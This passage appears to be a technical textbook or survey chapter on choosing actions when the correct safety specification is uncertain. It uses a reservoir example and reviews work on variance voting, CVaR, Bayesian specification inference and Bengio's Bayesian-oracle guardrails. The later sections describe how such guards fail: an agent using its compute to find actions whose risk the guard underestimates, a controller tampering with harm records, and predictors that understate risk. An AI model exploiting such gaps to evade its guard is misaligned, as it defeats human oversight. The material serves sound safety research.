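The expectation treats a breach of C as being as bad as a breach of A. In ethics, critics consider the lack of a common scale the main obstacle to averaging over theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained simulated agents that were unsure which ethical theory to follow. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, their paper, illustrates the problem with units. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", a weighted sum gives the second far too much influence.

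They propose that each theory should have influence in proportion to its probability, whatever the scale of its scores. In one of their methods, *variance voting*, the agent rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options, then takes the weighted sum. Under a simple version of this method, P is the best of the three plans. C's scores vary far more than the others', from 0.02 to 0.4, so rescaling shrinks them the most. A 37-point gap between P and R under C then counts for about as much as a two-point gap under B.

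Variance voting can also change its answer when an irrelevant option is added. If the engineers add a fourth plan that floods homes every year, which nobody would choose, the scores under A and B become much more spread out, so the normalized differences between P and R under those candidates shrink and R becomes the best plan. Ecoffet and Lehman note that, by Arrow's impossibility theorem, every deterministic voting system has this kind of fault, sometimes chooses an option that all the theories rank below another, or follows a single theory.

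Their other method, *Nash voting*, gives each theory a budget of votes to spend on the actions it prefers. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that it can't choose an option that no theory ranks first. For the reservoir, it would rule out R, since P is best under A and B, and T is best under C. Gustafsson argues that variance normalisation can also lead to plans that are worse according to every theory.

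Scores are easier to compare across specifications than across ethical theories, because each score is the probability of the same kind of event, a breach. But the designers still need a way to compare how serious the breaches are. One strategy the encyclopedia describes is to start from what the theories agree on. All three candidate specifications forbid flooded homes, so the designers can give a flooded home a badness of 1 under each. They then have to decide how bad a flooded field is if B is right, and how bad a dry river is if C is right.

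Let these be f and d. Under each plan, the chance that only the fields flood, or that only the river runs dry, is the candidate's violation probability minus that of A. Multiplying by the weights gives the expected loss:

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| P | 0.001 + 0.0003f + 0.0399d |
| R | 0.004 + 0.0048f + 0.0026d |
| T | 0.02 |

When f and d both equal 1, these are the earlier expectations. Suppose the council decides that a flooded field is a tenth as bad as a flooded home. R is then the best plan as long as a dry river is between about 0.09 and 6 times as bad as a flooded home. Below that range P is better, and above it T is. The council only has to decide whether d lies in that range, and people who disagree about how bad a dry river is might well agree on that.

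Without a limit on badness, an unlikely candidate can dominate the decision. Someone could submit a draft that treats any release of water as a billion times worse than a flood, and it would decide the outcome even with a weight of one in a million. Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can outweigh any certain benefit. Scores between 0 and 1 prevent this, because a candidate with weight w can change the expectation by at most w. If designers add factors like d, they should cap them for the same reason.

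### When the worst case leaves no acceptable plan

Suppose an angling club submits a fourth candidate, that the dam must not alter the river's flow at all. Every plan is certain to break it. The worst case is then 1 for all three plans, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a town that insists on a pass mark under every candidate has to reject them all. The worst case doesn't depend on the weights, so this happens even though almost nobody thinks the club is right. The expectation would rise by the same amount for every plan, leaving their order unchanged.

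Pessimism can also stop a system from acting even when each candidate specification can be satisfied. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. They study robots that infer a distribution over reward functions from human demonstrations. They argue that considering only the worst reward function makes such a robot too cautious, while considering only the average can make it reckless.

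The result also depends on whether the designers take the worst case for each state or for a whole trajectory, a distinction made in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023). In the reservoir example, a controller that assumed the worst each day would avoid flooding the fields on Monday because B might be right, and avoid a dry river on Tuesday because C might be. It would obey a stricter requirement than any of the three drafts, since none of them forbids both.

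Judging plans by regret removes the deadlock, because every plan does equally well under the club's candidate, which therefore no longer affects the comparison. The lowest available violation probabilities under A, B and C are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.02, so the largest regret is 0.38 for P, 0.018 for R and 0.019 for T, which makes R the best by 0.001. Regret also depends on which plans are available. A new plan that almost never let the river run dry but flooded the fields nine years in ten could raise R's regret under C enough to make T the best. Brown and colleagues measure regret against the demonstrator's policy instead of the best available one, which for the reservoir would mean comparing each plan with the old operating rule.

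Their main proposal is a compromise between the average and the worst case. *Conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst part of a distribution. If X is the score under an uncertain candidate and higher is better, the average over the worst share 1 − α is

CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / (1 − α) )

where σ ends up as the cut-off between the worst share and the rest. For the reservoir, the designers average the violation probabilities over the candidates that are worst for each plan, until they have used up the chosen share of the weight.

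| Share of the weight | P | R | T | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10 per cent | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | T |
| Worst 20 per cent | 0.201 | 0.025 | 0.02 | T |
| Worst 50 per cent | 0.081 | 0.019 | 0.02 | R |
| All | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.02 | R |

The best plan changes from T to R when the share reaches about 46 per cent. P is never best, because its figure always includes the dry river. Brown and colleagues contrast this measure with *value at risk*, which uses only the score at the boundary of the worst share and ignores the scores beyond it. With the share at 10 per cent, value at risk gives P a violation probability of 0.002 and ranks it best, for the same reason that the chance constraint did.

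The designer can mix conditional value at risk with the average, choosing a more cautious mixture for a car than for a vacuum cleaner. The best policy for the mixture can be found with a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, whereas optimising value at risk is NP-hard. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions, such as water levels and gate positions.

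These methods are for reward functions, which are easier to combine than formulas. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out that maximising the expected reward over a distribution is the same as planning with the average reward function, so the planner needs only that one function. Temporal formulas have no average, so a planner must track what each one still requires. The tail average also works for formulas, since a verifier can calculate it for a finished plan from each candidate's violation probability. But the designers still have to choose the share, and for the reservoir the choice between 40 and 50 per cent decides whether homes flood in 2 per cent of years or 0.4 per cent.

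## Where the candidates and their weights come from

Somebody has to supply the list of candidate specifications and the weight of each. The reservoir's designers could hold a meeting and pick numbers. They could also start from rough numbers and revise them using evidence of what people want, such as records of past operation or an engineer's verdict on them. *Bayes' rule* gives the arithmetic:

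new weight of φ = old weight of φ × P(evidence | φ) / P(evidence)

The *likelihood*, P(evidence | φ), is how probable the evidence would be if φ were the right specification. P(evidence) is the average likelihood over all the candidates, weighted by their old weights. Dividing by it makes the new weights add up to 1. Statisticians call the old weights the *prior* and the new ones the *posterior*.

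### Building the list and the first weights

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, used Bayes' rule to infer formulas in linear temporal logic from people's demonstrations of a task. There is no limit to the number of such formulas, so they considered only those that fit a template:

φ = (conditions that always hold) ∧ (subtasks to finish eventually) ∧ (orders between subtasks)

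The designers supply the predicates and the labelling rule, and the method infers which conditions, subtasks and orders belong in the formula. Suppose the reservoir's designers supply three conditions that might have to hold at all times: homes stay dry, fields stay dry, and the river keeps flowing. A formula can include or omit each one, so there are eight candidates. Drafts A (homes), B (homes and fields) and C (homes and river) are three of them.

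Shah and colleagues' prior includes each condition and each subtask independently with probability 0.8. For the reservoir, this would give A a weight of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, and B and C 0.128 each. The formula requiring all three conditions, which nobody drafted, would get 0.512. The designers would have to justify the 0.8 or replace it with their own figure.

The orders between subtasks also need a prior, and the researchers tried three. Prior 1 puts all the subtasks in a single sequence. Prior 2 splits them into separate chains, with no required order between chains. Prior 3 arranges them in trees, where each subtask must come before everything that branches from it, and tends to produce longer chains. Because there are too many formulas to score them all, a program draws 10,000 samples, picking formulas with high posterior probability more often. A formula's weight is its share of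 the samples.

### What a good record suggests

The researchers compared two likelihoods. The *complexity-independent* one gives a demonstration a probability of 1 − ε if it satisfies the formula and ε if it doesn't, where ε is a small allowance for mistakes. The *complexity-based* one gives a higher likelihood to stricter formulas that the demonstration satisfies. It treats each clause as a coin toss, so a person who wasn't trying to satisfy a formula with *n* clauses would do so by luck with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each extra clause halves that probability and so doubles the likelihood.

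Suppose the designers feed in logs of uneventful years, in which homes and fields stayed dry and the river kept flowing. These logs satisfy all three drafts. Draft A has one clause, and B and C each have two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Complexity-independent, after any number of years | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Complexity-based, after 1 year | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
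| Complexity-based, after 10 years | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the first simulated test, an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. The complexity-independent likelihood put too much weight on simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied but that ruled out little. The complexity-based likelihood came closer to the true formula, and its list of candidates shrank as demonstrations accumulated.

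That advantage may not carry over to the reservoir. Nobody in the simulation visits four places in the right order by luck, but fields stay dry in most years whatever the operators intend. Ten dry years are therefore weak evidence that the operators were protecting the fields. Under the coin-toss assumption, those years count as strong evidence and nearly eliminate A.

The researchers also tested the method on 71 demonstrations of people setting a table. With prior 2, it identified the true specification. With prior 3 and all 71 demonstrations, the most likely formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon, which happened in all but four of the demonstrations. People may place the fork first out of habit, and demonstrations alone don't show whether an order is a habit or a rule. Shah and colleagues point out that such extra ordering requirements over-constrain the task without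 causing incorrect behaviour. That is true of setting a table, but not of running a reservoir, where an extra requirement competes with the others for water.

One NIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper called the experiments far too simple to show the method's value, and another objected that the results came from a single run.

### Learning from a rejected log

A log of a bad year is also useful if someone labels it unacceptable. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to learn from both accepted and rejected examples. In the simpler version, a rejection has probability 1 − ε under any formula the example breaks and ε under any formula it satisfies.

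Suppose an engineer reads the log of a year in which the river ran dry and nothing flooded, and rejects it. The log breaks only C. With ε at 0.1, the update is:

| Candidate | Old weight | Chance of rejection | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1/6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1/2 |

The products add up to 0.18, and dividing each by 0.18 gives the new weights. A is still twice as likely as B, because the log contains no flood and so gives no evidence about whether fields matter.

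C is now the most likely candidate, so a town that follows the most likely candidate switches from plan P to plan T, which keeps the reservoir full. One verdict on one log therefore makes flooded homes twenty times as likely. A town that minimises the expected violation would keep the intermediate plan R, because its expected violation of 0.0197 is slightly below T's 0.02.

A second rejection of a similar log would raise C to 0.9 and make T the best plan by that measure too. But the calculation treats the two verdicts as independent. If the same engineer rejected both logs for the same reason, the second verdict should raise C by much less.

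The supervised paper's main test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had met three objectives, such as losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The researchers repeatedly inferred formulas from 18 exercises and used them to predict the verdicts on the other six. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. With prior 2, the formulas scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three objectives, while neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. The networks were a weak baseline because they tended to predict the most common outcome every time.

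The formulas are more informative than the scores. For the objective about friendly losses, the inferred formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the enemy to lose 75 per cent of its fighters. Neither requirement has anything to do with the objective, but both were often met in exercises that achieved it. An expert can read the formula and delete the irrelevant clauses, which nobody could do with the neural network.

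### Comparing people with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, replace the coin tosses with a calculation of how easy each formula is to satisfy by accident. Let *q* be the probability that random actions satisfy φ, and *p* the probability that the demonstrator does. The likelihood of a demonstration is then

P(demonstration | φ) = P(random actions produce it) × p/q, if it satisfies φ

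P(demonstration | φ) = P(random actions produce it) × (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it doesn't

This likelihood assumes the least about the demonstrator's behavior among all likelihoods that match the demonstrator's success rate. Choosing it follows the principle of *maximum entropy*.

Suppose random gate settings would keep homes dry in 95 years out of 100, and both homes and fields dry in 80. If the operators have succeeded every year, an uneventful year is 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19 times as likely under B as under A. Ten such years favour B by a factor of about 5.6, compared with 1,024 under the coin-toss assumption.

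In practice the method estimates *p* from the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula. As a result, a formula and its opposite get the same score, so a record without floods would be equally good evidence for "homes never flood" and "homes always flood". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that had already been given the task of recharging while avoiding lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it one more rule, that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. The grammar produced 930 candidates. If the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one formula implies the other, the stricter one always scores at least as well, so the program had to calculate *q* for only 172 candidates. It found exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds.

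The preference for strict formulas that speeds up the search also makes overfitting more likely. If the operators happened never to open the third gate on a Sunday, "homes stay dry and the third gate stays shut on Sundays" will score higher than "homes stay dry". A prior that penalises arbitrary clauses would help. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) regard good priors as essential for avoiding overfitting, but leave open how to set them.

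### A written objective as evidence

Designers often already have a written objective, which can also serve as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as an observation about what she wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind. The method infers a distribution over the true reward from the written reward and the training environment, and the system then plans cautiously in new environments. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce side effects and reward hacking.

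The same reasoning works for specifications. Suppose an engineer has written "no flooded homes" and meant either A or B, with A twice as likely beforehand. If she meant A, she would write those words with probability 0.9. If she meant B, the probability depends on the storms she used for testing. If homes and fields flooded together in every test storm, a rule about homes would have protected the fields too, and she could easily have left the fields out, say with probability 0.5. B's weight is then 0.5/(2 × 0.9 + 0.5), or about 22 per cent. If one test storm flooded only fields, she would probably have noticed the gap, so the probability falls to 0.05 and B's weight to about 3 per cent.

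*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment that need not work in the others, and the method combines the rewards as independent observations. The reservoir's engineers could write one rule for spring thaws and another for summer droughts.

### Experts who disagree and language models that suggest

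In their work on planning with uncertain specifications, Shah and colleagues use a distribution over formulas to represent two kinds of uncertainty. In one, a robot has only seen dishes set down before cutlery and can't tell whether the order is a coincidence or a convention. In the other, two culinary experts hold strong and opposite opinions about the order. The teacher in the first case meant something definite, which more demonstrations may reveal. In the second case, the weights describe how opinion is divided, and further evidence about each expert would only confirm the division.

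Bayes' rule gives a badly misleading answer if designers mistake disagreement between people for error. Suppose 1,000 residents judge the log with the dry river, and 300 reject it. If the designers assume that one specification is right for everybody and that each resident errs independently a tenth of the time, each rejection multiplies the odds of C, which rejects the log, against A, which accepts it, by 9, and each acceptance divides them by 9. The 400 extra acceptances multiply A's odds by 9⁴⁰⁰, so C's weight becomes practically zero, and the designers have treated the opinion of 300 people as noise. They would do better to keep a separate distribution for each group and decide openly how much influence each group should have.

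Language models can produce candidates with little effort. One of the 2026 translation systems described earlier takes an ambiguous English sentence and returns a scored list of temporal formulas. Designers could rescale those scores to add up to 1 and use them as a prior. However, the scores measure how well each formula fits the wording, not how likely the speaker is to want it. The list also covers only readings of that sentence. Readings of "Don't let the river flood the town" differ on whether flooded cellars and gardens count, but none of them covers drought, which the speaker may also want to prevent.

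Designers could also ask a model to suggest requirements that nobody has written down, then weigh the suggestions against logs and verdicts. The same model shouldn't supply the verdicts, since it would probably miss the same things when judging that it missed when drafting.

### Evidence that cannot separate the candidates

Some candidates stay tied however much evidence arrives. The ratio of two weights changes only when the evidence is more probable under one candidate than under the other:

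new weight of A / new weight of B = (old weight of A / old weight of B) × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

Suppose homes and fields flood together in every storm on record, as they do when a storm spills over the dam. Every log then breaks both A and B or neither. With the complexity-independent likelihood, A remains twice as likely as B however many such logs we collect. Statisticians say that such data do not *identify* the right candidate. Learning a reward from behaviour has an extreme version of this problem. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note, a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out.

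If A and B agree on everything that can happen on this river, choosing the wrong one does no harm until something changes. A new embankment might protect the homes but leave the fields exposed, and A and B would then require different gate settings. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show the same problem with an ordinary reward learned from demonstrations. On the original map, a robot maximising the reward avoided the lava. After the researchers removed one charging station, the robot went through the lava to maximise the same reward.

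More of the same data won't help, but a different kind may. The designers could simulate a year in which only fields flood and ask the engineer to judge it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that asks the designer to choose between reward functions, using the questions whose answers should reveal most about the true reward. The comparisons cover mediocre behaviour as well as the best, so they give information that examples of ideal behaviour would not. In test environments, the method substantially outperformed plain inverse reward design.

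### A wrong model of the person

Every likelihood depends on assumptions about how people behave. The update on the dry-river log used a probability of 0.1 that an engineer who cared only about homes would reject it. Suppose she also dislikes dry rivers because they bring complaints, and would reject such a log half the time. The new weights are then 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17, and A is still the most likely candidate. The switch from P to T happens only if her probability of rejecting the log is below 0.15. The designers would need dozens of her verdicts, on logs whose acceptability they already knew, to tell a probability of 0.1 from one of 0.2.

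A wrong likelihood also does more harm as evidence accumulates. Suppose A is right and the engineer rejects six such logs out of ten. Designers who keep the figures 0.9 and 0.1 will conclude that C is about 13 times as likely as A, and after 60 rejections out of 100, about two billion billion times as likely.

Maximum-entropy inference has an error of this kind. The original version lets a person's predicted actions depend on chance events that haven't happened yet, as if the reservoir's operators already knew about Thursday's storm. An operator surprised by an unforecast storm can then look like one who didn't mind a flood. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia showed this with a single failed demonstration, in which the wind blew a simulated agent off course as it tried to reach a charging station without touching lava. The original version ranked the true task last of three, and all three below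 having no task. Their *causal* version lets each action depend only on what has happened so far, and it made the true task more than three times as likely as any alternative.

In a second test, the researchers used six demonstrations, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping. The true task ranked first among eight candidates, with a log-likelihood of 27 relative to having no task. The runner-up, which left out the rule about lava, had 15. With equal priors, this makes the true task about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up. That is a large margin for six demonstrations, but the researchers knew exactly how often the agent slipped, whereas nobody knows an engineer's habits that precisely.

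### The right specification is not on the list

If a candidate starts with a weight of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it there:

new weight = 0 × P(evidence | φ) / P(evidence) = 0

No amount of evidence can raise a candidate's weight from zero. But a candidate that starts with a weight of one in a million will hold most of the weight after seven rejections like the one in the reservoir example, if each is nine times as probable under that candidate as under its rivals.

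Shah and colleagues ran into the problem in their second simulated test, where an agent had to visit three places in order and two others at any time. Prior 1 allows only complete sequences, so it gave the true formula no weight. They left prior 1 out of the test, which they could do because they already knew the true formula. With ten or more demonstrations, priors 2 and 3 both placed the true formula among their five most likely. The template also cannot express the requirement that the river recover after *every* drought, so that requirement has zero weight under all three priors.

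The weights do not show whether the right specification is missing from the candidates. Suppose the right specification for the reservoir is "no flooded homes, and no release cold enough to kill spawning fish", but nobody drafted it. The engineer rejects ten logs that contain cold releases but neither floods nor a dry river. Each rejection has probability 0.1 under A, B and C alike, so the weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The only sign of trouble is the denominator, P(evidence), which is now one in ten billion because the rejections are almost impossible under every candidate. Designers should therefore monitor P(evidence) as well as the weights.

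One remedy is a wider prior. A NIPS reviewer suggested merging the three priors for orders into one, for example by drawing from each with probability one-third, which would have given the true formula in the second test some weight from the start. A larger grammar also helps, but it takes longer to search and can only combine predicates already supplied, so no formula can forbid a "cold release" if nobody has defined one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia ask whether a specification could be mutated systematically to fit the evidence better, but leave the question open.

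Designers can also reserve some weight for "none of these". Suppose they give it a weight of 0.01 and assume that, if it is right, the engineer rejects any log half the time. If she rejects a log that satisfies every draft, the weight of "none of these" rises to about 5 per cent. After three such rejections, it reaches 56 per cent. A verifier can't check a policy against "none of these", because it contains no requirement. But once it holds most of the weight, the designers know to ask the engineer why she rejected those logs.

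## Acting while the right specification is unknown

The controller has to set the gates every morning, even if nobody knows which draft is right. The designers can install a guard that blocks any setting that might be too dangerous, or have the controller propose a setting and wait for a person to approve it. Both methods make the controller more cautious when it is uncertain, and both can fail if the truth is not among the possibilities the system considers.

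### A veto based on a cautious theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is about a guard that checks each action just before the system takes it. The guard can't calculate the true probability of harm, meaning any breach of the safety specification, because the correct *theory* of the world is unknown. It has to use a posterior over theories to find a bound that the true probability is unlikely to exceed.

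They compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee follows its average opinion, the other members can outvote the one who is right. Following the most alarmed member is always safe, but then a single implausible theory can block everything. Their guard therefore takes into account how plausible each theory is.

Suppose the controller proposes to keep the reservoir nearly full during a storm, and the engineers have three theories about the old embankment.

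| Theory | Posterior | Chance that homes flood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Leaking | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.00475 |
| Close to failing | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.003 |

The products add up to the average chance of a flood, about 0.9 per cent. The most alarming theory gives 60 per cent. The guard picks "leaking", the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate of 5 per cent. If the limit is 2 per cent, this guard blocks the plan, while a guard that used the average would allow it.

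The proof that this figure is high enough takes one line. Let τ* be the true theory, τ̃ the one the guard picked, P the posterior and h the chance of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

P(τ*) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) · h(τ*)

The first inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than τ*, and the second holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

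The true theory is certain to take the lead eventually, and keep it, under four assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The theories can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.
- The true theory starts with a weight above zero.
- No two theories predict exactly the same data.

The theorem does not give the number of observations needed. If the embankment is close to failing, the true chance of a flood is 60 per cent, and the guard's estimate of 5 per cent is far too low because the data have not yet made that theory the most probable.

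### When the data are not independent

River data are not independent, because wet days tend to follow wet days and today's gate setting affects tomorrow's gauge reading. For such data, Bengio and colleagues rely on a weaker result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior probability, however long the system runs.

When the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior probability does not rise on average. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Otherwise, you could make money on average by buying a share with that price and selling it if it reached 20 times what you paid. So the true theory's posterior has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its starting value.

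The guard can therefore keep a shortlist of theories. It ranks the theories from most to least likely and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the shortlist. In that case, the highest chance of harm under any shortlisted theory is at least as high as the true chance.

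Suppose the three embankment theories each started with a weight of one-third. For δ = 0.05, α must be just under 0.017. The "close to failing" theory, with a posterior of 0.005, drops off the shortlist, and the guard's estimate is 5 per cent. For δ = 0.01, α must be just under 0.0033, so the theory stays on the shortlist and the estimate rises to 60 per cent. A designer who wants more confidence in the bound has to accept a higher bound.

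A bound that fails with probability 0.05 can't support the town's limit of 1 in 100,000. If the designers set δ at 1 in 100,000 instead, α falls to about 3 in a million, and hardly any theory ever leaves the shortlist. The designers also need to know how small the true theory's starting weight might be, which in practice means using the smallest starting weight on the list.

### A slot machine that explodes

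Bengio and colleagues tested these guards on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Ten yes-or-no features describe each lever, and a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 that are equally likely at the start, determines which features pay. A lever's average payout is the number of its features that pay, and each payout varies randomly around that average. The game lasts 25 pulls, but it ends early if a payout exceeds a threshold and the machine explodes. Because high payouts cause the explosion, the game imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

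The agent learns about the pattern from the payouts and prefers levers it expects to pay well. Each guard blocks any lever whose estimated chance of explosion is above a limit C, and the game ends if the guard blocks them all. One guard estimates this chance by averaging over the posterior, two use the bounds described above, and a "cheating" guard uses the true pattern.

Over 10,000 games, the shortlist guard rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every lever, so the agent rarely died but earned little. For values in between, it performed much like the guard that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guard designed for independent data was about as cautious as the shortlist guard with a low α, though the data here are not independent.

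With 1,024 equally likely patterns, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. For larger α, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous levers. When a lever's true chance of exploding was 0.5, a guard with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

Even the cheating guard allowed frequent explosions when C was 0.1. Taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. Risk accumulates over repeated actions, so the reservoir's daily limit would have to be roughly a 365th of its annual limit.

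### From unknown facts to an unknown specification

The question is whether the same guard can handle both the embankment theories, which disagree about facts, and the three drafts, which disagree about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in principle. They describe the safety constraint as unknown and say that developers needn't write it down as long as some process supplies information about harm, but they leave building that process to future work. For a specification stated in ordinary language, they assume that the posterior covers its possible meanings.

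A theory can then be a pair, one account of the river and one draft. Rain gauges give the same readings whether the council or the farmers are right, so two pairs that differ only in the draft predict the same data. The fourth assumption rules this out, so the bound for independent data no longer applies. The bound for dependent data still applies, because its proof doesn't require theories to predict different data.

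But that bound helps little here, because if nothing in the data distinguishes the drafts, their weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for ever. With δ at 0.05, α is just under 0.005, so all three drafts remain on the shortlist and the guard evaluates every plan by its worst case. P, R and T all failed that test at a limit of 1 per cent.

To distinguish between the drafts, the guard needs observations labelled as harm, such as an engineer's verdicts on past years. But Bengio and colleagues point out that such a label could mean either "harm has occurred" or "someone has recorded harm". Both theories fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. Once the records contain errors, the second theory fits better, because the data are the records.

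This can happen quickly, as with the insurance claims from the thaw. Suppose the theory about actual floods gives a misfiled claim a probability of 0.1, and the theory about what the insurer records gives it 0.9. Each misfiled claim then makes the second theory nine times as likely relative to the first, and three such claims make it 729 times as likely. The guarantee still holds, but it covers recorded floods rather than the actual floods the residents care about.

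Bengio and colleagues offer a partial defence. If α is small enough, both theories are probably on the shortlist until the records first go wrong. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the theory about actual harm, the guard can block the first attempt to tamper. This protects an accurate gauge from a controller that might disconnect it, but it doesn't help when an insurer has filed claims the wrong way from the beginning.

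### Missing theories, computing costs and excess caution

Every version of the bound requires the true theory to have a starting weight above zero, so the missing-candidate problem applies here too. Bengio and colleagues show how badly a posterior can behave when this condition fails. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories with any weight put its chance of heads at 60 per cent and 40 per cent. After 400 tosses, a surplus of 20 heads over tails is ordinary, and it makes the first theory about 3,300 times as likely as the second. Later the surplus will reverse and the second theory will look nearly certain, and the posterior will keep swinging between the two without ever settling.

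If the data are independent and one of the wrong theories is closer to the truth than the others, the posterior settles on that theory. The guard then has a sound bound on the chance of harm that the theory predicts, but the theory may still be wrong about a critical storm.

Computing the posterior is also hard. Realistic theories of a river, let alone of a society, are too large and numerous to enumerate, and the guard must search for a cautious theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and propose cautious theories. They note that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior.

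In his blog post about the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that such estimates can approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, even with limited data. A guard of this kind could therefore become safer as AI becomes more powerful. But the agent would also have more computing power, and could use it to search for actions whose risk the guard underestimates. Bengio lists this as an open problem and offers no solution.

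Excess caution is another problem. A simple theory that fits all the data may treat harmless actions as harmful, and more data of the same kind won't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues suggest letting a human mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. Under some policies, systems that produce text can't avoid excess caution. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string. If no algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof gives no error rate for practical use. It also doesn't apply to a controller with ten gate settings, where excess caution comes from the theories the controller considers.

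In the slot-machine test, the game ended when the guard rejected every lever. But blocking every gate setting in a storm could be as dangerous as shutting the controller down, so the designers need a separately checked fallback.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio's *Scientist AI* programme aims to build a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own, partly so that it can serve as a guard for systems that act. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Training rewards the predictor for agreeing with the posterior given a fixed set of data, and does not depend on what happens in the world after the predictor answers.

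Designers state the harmful event as a sentence. The posterior can keep several readings of that sentence, so a dangerous reading raises the estimated risk even if it isn't the most likely one. The guard withholds a prediction if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the *log-odds* of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. Unlike the shortlist, this guard uses the probability averaged over the whole posterior, which was 0.9 per cent rather than 5 per cent in the embankment example, so the designers have to provide the extra caution through the threshold.

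When risks are small, log-odds respond mainly to proportional changes. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent increases the log-odds by 1.1, while raising it from 50 to 60 per cent increases them by only 0.4. A guard with a threshold of 1 on the increase would block the first change and allow the second, which adds fifty times as much risk. A town would also want a limit on the probability of harm.

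Small permitted increases can also accumulate. If 365 daily decisions each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects add up, the odds of harm over the year are about 38 times as high. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a limit on each decision doesn't imply one on the whole deployment, and that designers must establish the connection separately.

Their main theorem concerns whether training might produce a predictor that systematically understates risk. It compares predictors that fit the training data about equally well. The probability of a dangerous one is at most

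C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can severely harm 100 users only if the guard wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If 1 in 100 predictors makes any one of those errors, and the errors are independent, about 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes them all.

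They call that figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors are often correlated. If one predictor in a hundred treats a certain soothing tone as always harmless, that same one in a hundred makes all 10,000 errors. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice, so the theorem identifies what a safety case would have to show but doesn't yet provide the numbers.

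The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or harms that take only one wrong approval, as a flood may. Bengio and colleagues leave open which event the designers should name as harmful, calling it an important and very difficult question of values.

### Asking someone who knows

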